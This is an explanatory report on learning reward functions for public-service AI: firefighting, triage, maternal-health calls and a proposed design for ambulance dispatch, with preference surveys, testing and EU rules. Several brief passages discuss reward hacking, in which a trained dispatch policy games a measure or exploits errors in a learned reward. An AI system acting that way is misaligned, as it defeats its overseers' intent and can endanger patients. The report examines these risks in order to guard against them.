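| 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 22.5 | 4.5 |

Comparing the candidates by total score selects candidate 1, comparing them by the product of their scores selects candidate 2, and comparing them by their lowest score selects candidate 3. If a language model chose alone, nobody would know which of these rules, if any, it had used. Here the official has to pick a rule and can be asked to defend it. She can also add a request to maximise everyone's total benefit or to leave the distribution across education levels unchanged, and the adjudicator scores those requests like any other.

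In simulated tests, the rewards the adjudicator selected fitted multi-part instructions significantly better than those the language model selected alone. Verma and colleagues also prove a guarantee on the quality of the selected reward when the scores contain errors, which matters because a simulator's estimate of who will benefit is never exact.

The method treats each part of one instruction as a voter, so the official who writes the instruction decides how many voters there are. If she lists low-income mothers twice in slightly different words, the products become 200, 196 and 112.5, and candidate 1 replaces candidate 2 as the choice. Repeating a request doesn't change any candidate's lowest score. ARMMAN could give the method a firmer basis by letting mothers and health workers propose the requests, but it would still have to decide whose requests to include.

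### Comparing the three lines of work

| | Firefighting | Military triage | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the judgements | Simulated firefighters | 64 military medical staff, and researchers who wrote scenarios | Written instructions |
| What the method produces | A reward for each value, with weights for each agent or group | Decisions that match a person's measured attributes | A reward function in computer code |
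| Tests beyond simulated agents | None | Trust ratings, choices between systems and behaviour in virtual reality | None of the learned rewards |

Only the firefighting studies fit rewards to comparisons and then train policies on those rewards, but they use no human answers. The triage research uses human answers to set a target profile rather than to fit a reward function. If a system aligned to that profile makes a bad decision, a reviewer can check the profile and the ratings, but there is no reward function to correct with further comparisons.

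The public health work is the closest to an operating service. Behari and colleagues report that earlier bandit policies cut the decline in mothers' engagement by about 30% in real use. Those policies had a fixed reward that counted every listener equally, and everyone involved could measure their success. The result supports using such policies to allocate scarce calls. It provides no evidence about rewards that a language model writes to favour one group, because their success depends on whether the people affected accept the priority.

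Firefighting may be the easiest field in which to collect the missing human judgements. Osman and colleagues built their simulator to train recruits, so trainees and instructors could compare its runs as part of their courses. Researchers could fit the two rewards to some of the comparisons, train a policy for each set of weights and ask a different group of firefighters to judge the results. Even a few hundred answers would show whether experienced crews agree on what counts as professional, which the simulated studies had to assume.

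## Building and checking a learned objective for ambulance dispatch

None of the studies of firefighting, triage and public health used real people's comparisons to train a policy. A county that wanted to do so for ambulance dispatch would have to combine tested methods with others that have only been proposed. One possible design has four steps.

| Step | What the county does | Evidence so far |
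|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns its objectives into a few measurable outcomes | A method with proofs, and one indirect test in simulation |
| 2 | Asks residents questions that narrow down the weights | Proofs, and simulations in which computers gave the answers |
| 3 | Fixes the legal limits and the rule for combining answers | Proposal |
| 4 | Tests the policy on past calls, in a simulator and alongside dispatchers | Replays and simulations by researchers; the rest is a proposal |

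### From objectives to measurable outcomes

For the first step, the county could follow *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, which Shi and Knox published in August 2026. Officials would list everything they want from dispatch and ask why each item matters. Sending the nearest crew, avoiding roadworks and keeping an ambulance in the town centre probably all matter because they bring help sooner, so officials would merge them into one fundamental objective. This guards against rewarding practices that merely accompany good results.

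Officials then choose outcomes that measure each objective. If nothing measures an objective, Shi and Knox suggest splitting it into more concrete parts. If an outcome arrives too late for training, such as survival a month later, they suggest using its causes instead. If a policy could game one measure, they suggest adding others that are hard to game at the same time. For example, the county could check the arrival times in the dispatch log against the ambulances' satellite positions.

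The outcomes on the resulting list usually overlap. To shorten the list, the county draws a graph of which outcomes cause which and assigns each one a measurement cost. An outcome counts as covered if it is in the reward, or if it has causes on the graph and all of them are covered. A standard network-flow algorithm then finds the cheapest set of outcomes that covers everything the county cares about.

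Suppose the county cares about the average wait, patients' survival and sick leave among crews. On its graph, survival depends on the waits in the town and the far district and on crews' skills, while sick leave depends on overtime. Measuring survival costs 10, sick leave 3, skills 2 and each other variable 1. Rewarding the three outcomes directly costs 14, while rewarding the two waits, skills and overtime covers the same outcomes for 5.

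Removing the average wait loses no information, because the average is nine-tenths of the town's wait plus one-tenth of the far district's. Weights of 1 on the average and 0.3 on the far district's wait then become 0.9 on the town's wait and 0.4 on the far district's.

Replacing survival with its causes is riskier. If the graph omits crews' skills, survival seems to depend only on the two waits, and a policy trained on those waits may send a basic crew to a cardiac arrest when a paramedic is only two minutes farther away. Shi and Knox assume that someone can determine the causes, and they report no experiment with the framework.

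### Questions that narrow the weights

The second step sets the weights on the two outcomes. Only their ratio matters, so the weight on the county's average wait can be fixed at 1, leaving one unknown, $w$, the weight on the far district's wait. Suppose the county assumes that $w$ is between 0 and 1. Each question offers a resident a shorter wait in the far district in exchange for a longer average wait. The amounts are chosen so that accepting and refusing would be equally good if $w$ were at the midpoint of the remaining range.

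| Far district's wait falls by | Average wait rises by | Resident accepts? | Remaining range for $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 minutes | No | 0 to 0.5 |
| 4 minutes | 1 minute | Yes | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 minutes | 1.5 minutes | No | 0.25 to 0.375 |

These answers already imply that she would choose plan B over plans A and C, although nobody has asked her about any of them. Seven questions would narrow the range to less than 0.01.

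The same idea works with more outcomes. If two options differ by $\Delta x$, a list of the differences in each outcome, then choosing the first implies

$$w \cdot \Delta x \ge 0$$

where $w$ is now the list of weights. With two weights, this condition draws a line through the space of possible weights and rules out everything on one side. With three, it draws a plane. Shi and Knox have a computer find a central point in the remaining region and invent a pair of options whose dividing plane passes through it, so that either answer removes a large part of the region.

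The number of questions is known to grow in proportion to $n \log(nR/\varepsilon)$, for $n$ outcomes, a starting region of size $R$ and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. This is mainly because a region with width $R$ in $n$ directions has a volume of about $R^n$, and the county wants to shrink it to about $\varepsilon^n$. If each answer halves the volume, this takes $n \log_2(R/\varepsilon)$ answers, so twice as many outcomes need roughly twice as many questions. The overall scale of the weights is arbitrary, which leaves only $n - 1$ directions to narrow down. To reach 1% of the starting width, the county would ideally need about 7 questions for two outcomes, 20 for four and 60 for ten. Randomly chosen pairs of nights would take many more, because all the weights still in the region would often predict the same answer.

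### When answers conflict

This procedure assumes that people answer consistently. Shi and Knox guarantee that the collected answers never contradict each other, but only because each question concerns something the earlier answers left open, which gives a resident no opportunity to contradict herself. Suppose her true weight is 0.6, but she answers the first question wrongly and so limits the estimate to weights below 0.5. Every later question then concerns weights in that range, so she accepts every trade, and the estimate ends up just under 0.5 with no sign of a conflict. When an estimate ends up this close to a limit set by an earlier answer, that answer may have been wrong.

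Mistakes are likely because the method selects questions on which a resident is nearly indifferent, and people waver most on those. If a resident answered each of seven independent questions correctly 86% of the time, roughly the consistency that Boerstler and colleagues found in contested cases, she would get all seven right only 35% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to 68% but require up to 21 questions.

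The county could instead treat each answer as evidence without ruling anything out. If the two halves of a range start out equally likely and answers are 86% reliable, one answer gives the favoured half a probability of 86%. Later answers can still make the other half more likely. Repeating a few early questions would help the county estimate how reliable the answers are. If a resident's answers stay divided, the county should record a range of weights for her.

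Disagreements between residents need different treatment, because they can arise without anyone making a mistake. The county should keep a separate range for each resident and combine the ranges afterwards.

### Language models in place of residents

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026) automates both steps with a method called EARS. One language model plays one or more stakeholders, and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might want, keep the objectives that the available data can measure, and write each one as code. For COVID-19 lockdowns, the outcomes might include the share of people critically ill and the severity of restrictions.

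A computer then generates hypothetical epidemics by drawing a value for each outcome from a plausible range. A question might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more critical cases under looser rules. The two options differ in at most two outcomes, and the computer picks the pairs on which the candidate reward functions disagree most. No policy has to be run, even in a simulator, until the reward function has been learned. A county using this method wouldn't need to dispatch ambulances badly to get examples of bad dispatching.

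Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill tested the learned rewards by comparing their rankings of 500 simulated runs with the true reward's ranking. A score of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings.

| Source of the answers | Lockdowns, with political cost | Lockdowns, without it | Insulin, for health | Insulin, for low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, with random errors | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
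| Language model with a detailed description | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The language model did well on insulin but much worse on lockdowns, especially when the true reward included the political backlash from tightening restrictions while infections were low. A score of 0.32 means ranking about two in three pairs of runs correctly. The model also worked from a more detailed description than most people could supply, because another language model had written it after reading the true reward's code. Still, asking for comparisons usually worked better than asking a language model to write the reward directly. For the health-focused insulin reward, writing it directly from the same description scored only 0.21.

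The experiment also supports choosing a few meaningful outcomes first. When the researchers skipped that stage and used every variable in the insulin simulator, the scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07.

Some of the scores may be too favourable. The researchers had to translate the true reward before they could use it to answer questions about invented epidemics, and they fitted the translation to the same runs they later used for testing. They didn't train any policies on the learned rewards. The test runs came from policies trained on the true reward, so the test couldn't show whether a new policy would exploit errors in a learned reward.

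No people answered the questions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to reason about physically impossible outcomes. In the county, an invented plan might combine an average wait of 3 minutes with a wait of 40 minutes in the far district, which is impossible because the far district's calls alone would bring the average to at least 4 minutes. A resident might reasonably refuse to answer a question about such a plan, though a language model would probably answer it.

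High scores show that the model followed a description of what somebody wanted. If the county asks the model to play a resident of the far district, its answers reflect whoever wrote the description and whatever the model learned about such people in training. A county could save residents a lot of time by using EARS to draft a list of outcomes and find confusing questions, but it would still need residents to set the weights.

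### Fixing the rules before training

The third step is to publish the rules before training begins, so that officials can't easily change them to suit the result. The document should list the actions the program may never take, such as withholding an available crew from a life-threatening call because of the caller's nationality. It should also state who will answer the questions, how the county will combine their weights (such as by the median or by a welfare function that favours the worst-off), and how far training may move the policy from current practice.

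The rules also need to cover survey results that don't settle which plan to choose. With the three plans from earlier, a weight below about 0.17 selects plan A, a weight between 0.17 and 0.25 selects plan C, and a higher weight selects plan B. If the survey puts the median between 0.22 and 0.28, the right choice could be either C or B. The document should specify in advance who decides in that case, and the elected council is the obvious candidate.

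### Replaying past calls

The fourth step begins with past calls. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026) replays the locations of historical incidents with real-time traffic estimates from Google. It compares several dispatch rules, including sending one ambulance, always sending one from each of two depots, and a selective rule that adds the second only when the first might be slow. Suppose the first depot's ambulance should take between 6 and 12 minutes and the second's between 8 and 14. The first ambulance's longest estimate is 4 minutes more than the second's shortest, so with a threshold of 3 minutes, the selective rule sends both.

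The study records when the first ambulance arrives and how many ambulances each rule sends. If it recorded only arrival time, always sending two would look best, since the earlier of two ambulances can't arrive later than either one alone. But both ambulances may then be busy when the next person calls.

The county should test its policy on calls made after the ones used for training. Aldridge and colleagues did this in their work on scaffold safety in New York, training on records from January 2020 to 2024 and keeping those from 2025 to March 2026 for a final test. The county should also measure outcomes that are not in the reward. Tonwe rewarded a program for choosing the fastest facility and then measured how often it did so. This shows that training worked, but not that the reward was right.

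Percentages can also mislead. Tonwe reports a reduction of over 35% in response times but compares it with a different quantity, the share of incidents (62.94%) for which a simple nearest-facility rule chose the fastest option. If the rule chose wrongly for 37% of calls but lost 30 seconds each time, correcting every mistake would shorten the average wait by only 11 seconds. The county should publish waits in minutes for each district.

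### What past calls cannot show

A dispatch log records what happened to each patient after dispatchers sent a particular ambulance. If the new policy would have sent a different one, nobody knows how that patient would have fared.

The effects also accumulate over a night. Suppose the new policy would match the dispatchers' decisions on 90% of calls, independently, and there are 40 calls a night. Every decision would then match on only about 1.5% of nights, or five a year. On the other nights, after the first mismatch, the log records ambulances in places where the new policy might not have put them.

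Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the calls on which dispatchers did what the new policy would do. If dispatchers sent the second-nearest ambulance to 5% of a certain kind of call, and the new policy always would, each of those calls counts as twenty. If they never sent it, weighting can't help. Dispatchers may also have had reasons that aren't in the log. Perhaps they sent the second-nearest ambulance only when the caller sounded calm, in which case those patients did well because they were less ill.

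Some emergencies never enter the log. People in the far district may drive to hospital because they expect a long wait for an ambulance. A faster service would receive calls from them that a replay of the log would leave out.

A simulator can fill these gaps, but only with assumptions about traffic, demand and patients. The county can test some of these assumptions by simulating current practice and comparing the results with the log. If the simulated wait in the far district is 12 minutes and the logged wait is 16, the simulator is wrong. A match is evidence that the simulator is accurate for current practice, but weaker evidence that it is accurate for a policy nobody has tried.

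### Shadow operation and stopping rules

In shadow operation, the program receives live calls and records what it would do, while dispatchers make every decision. At first they shouldn't see its advice, since the advice could influence the choices it is compared with. This stage can reveal faults that a replay misses, such as ambulance positions that arrive 40 seconds late or advice to send a crew whose shift has ended. Experienced dispatchers could later review the disagreements without knowing which choice came from the program.

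In shadow operation, ambulances go where the dispatcher sends them even when the program disagrees, and the program makes its next choice from the resulting positions. Shadow operation therefore cannot show whether the program's policy would gradually draw ambulances away from the far district. Detecting that requires a live trial. The county could let dispatchers see and overrule the program's advice in randomly chosen weeks, and compare these with the remaining weeks.

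The county should set stopping rules before the trial. A single breach of a legal limit could end it at once. Changes in waiting times are harder to judge because waits also vary by chance. If the far district makes 120 calls a month and its waits have a standard deviation of 6 minutes, the margin of error for the difference between two months' average waits is about a minute and a half. If the county stopped the trial after a one-minute increase, it would often be stopping because of chance variation.

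Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the county checks ten districts every week, and each check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, about 40% of weeks will have at least one. The county could set a higher threshold for each district or require two bad weeks in a row, but either change would delay the response to real harm. Survival is too slow a measure to rely on alone. The share of urgent calls that wait longer than 15 minutes would give an earlier warning.

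If the trial reveals a fault in the reward, the county can correct it with new comparisons, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, and then repeat the tests.

### EU rules for dispatch and triage

If the county were in the European Union, the AI Act would treat its program as high-risk. Point 5(d) of the Act's Annex III, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, covers systems for classifying emergency calls, triaging emergency patients, and dispatching or prioritizing police, firefighters or medical aid. The European Commission's online guide to this part of the Act, *Essential Services*, gives examples.

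| Status under point 5(d) | Examples |
|---|---|
| High-risk | Ranking 112 calls by urgency and routing responders; helping a call-taker judge how serious a call is; recommending where to send wildfire crews |
| Within scope but exempt | Preparing information on weather risks for commanders to assess; showing a commander where casualties are |
| Outside its scope | Transcribing calls; forecasting disasters without any link to dispatch; training responders in simulations |

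The European Commission counts systems that only advise call-takers as high-risk, so the county's program would be high-risk even if a dispatcher confirmed every recommendation. Point 5(d) would not cover a training simulator like the one for Catalan firefighters, but it would cover a dispatch program built with what researchers learned from that simulator.

High-risk systems must meet requirements that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act originally applied these requirements to systems like the county's from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date generally have to comply only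 if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't.

The same law makes it easier for the county to check whether waits differ by ethnicity. Subject to safeguards, it allows organisations that develop or use high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. None of these rules determines how much weight the far district's wait should have.

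### The objection that a learned reward hides a political choice

A critic could accept all these safeguards and still object that the county has hidden a political decision inside a technical procedure. On this view, elected politicians should decide in public who waits longer, and risk losing votes over it. Here the decision depends on the list of outcomes, the sample of residents, the wording of the questions and the rule for combining the answers. These look like technical details, but any of them can change which plan wins. An official could then tell the far district that its long waits reflect what residents want, although another reasonable sample would have produced a different answer. The rule may also be unfair even if it is published in advance to prevent the official from choosing the result.

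Defenders can reply that dispatch already contains such a choice. A service that judges itself by its average wait gives the far district no extra weight, and probably nobody voted for that either. Aldridge and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has an advantage over informal working rules because its objective is explicit, so a city can write equity into it. They add that the advantage depends on someone doing so from the outset.

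An explicit weight also gives residents a specific number to challenge. Suppose the county publishes a median weight of 0.15, which selects plan A. A resident of the far district can work out that a weight of 0.18 would select plan C and shorten her wait by three minutes. She can ask how many of her neighbours took part, and demand a new calculation with equal numbers of participants from each district. She could hardly challenge a dispatcher's habits, or a neural network that scores whole nights, in the same way.

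The reply therefore works only for rewards with a short list of readable weights, and even then the weights are not enough. A weight of 0.15 means little to most people until they see the waits it leads to, and people can't learn from it about outcomes the county left out. Training may also produce a policy that doesn't achieve what the weights imply. The county should publish the waits in each district under several different weights, along with the trial results.

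Residents also need someone with the power to change the weight. If the fitted weight takes effect automatically, the critic is right no matter how carefully the county collected the answers. The council should instead vote on the weight, using residents' answers as evidence, and vote again after the first year of results. Residents who still thought the weight was wrong would then know which councillors had supported it.
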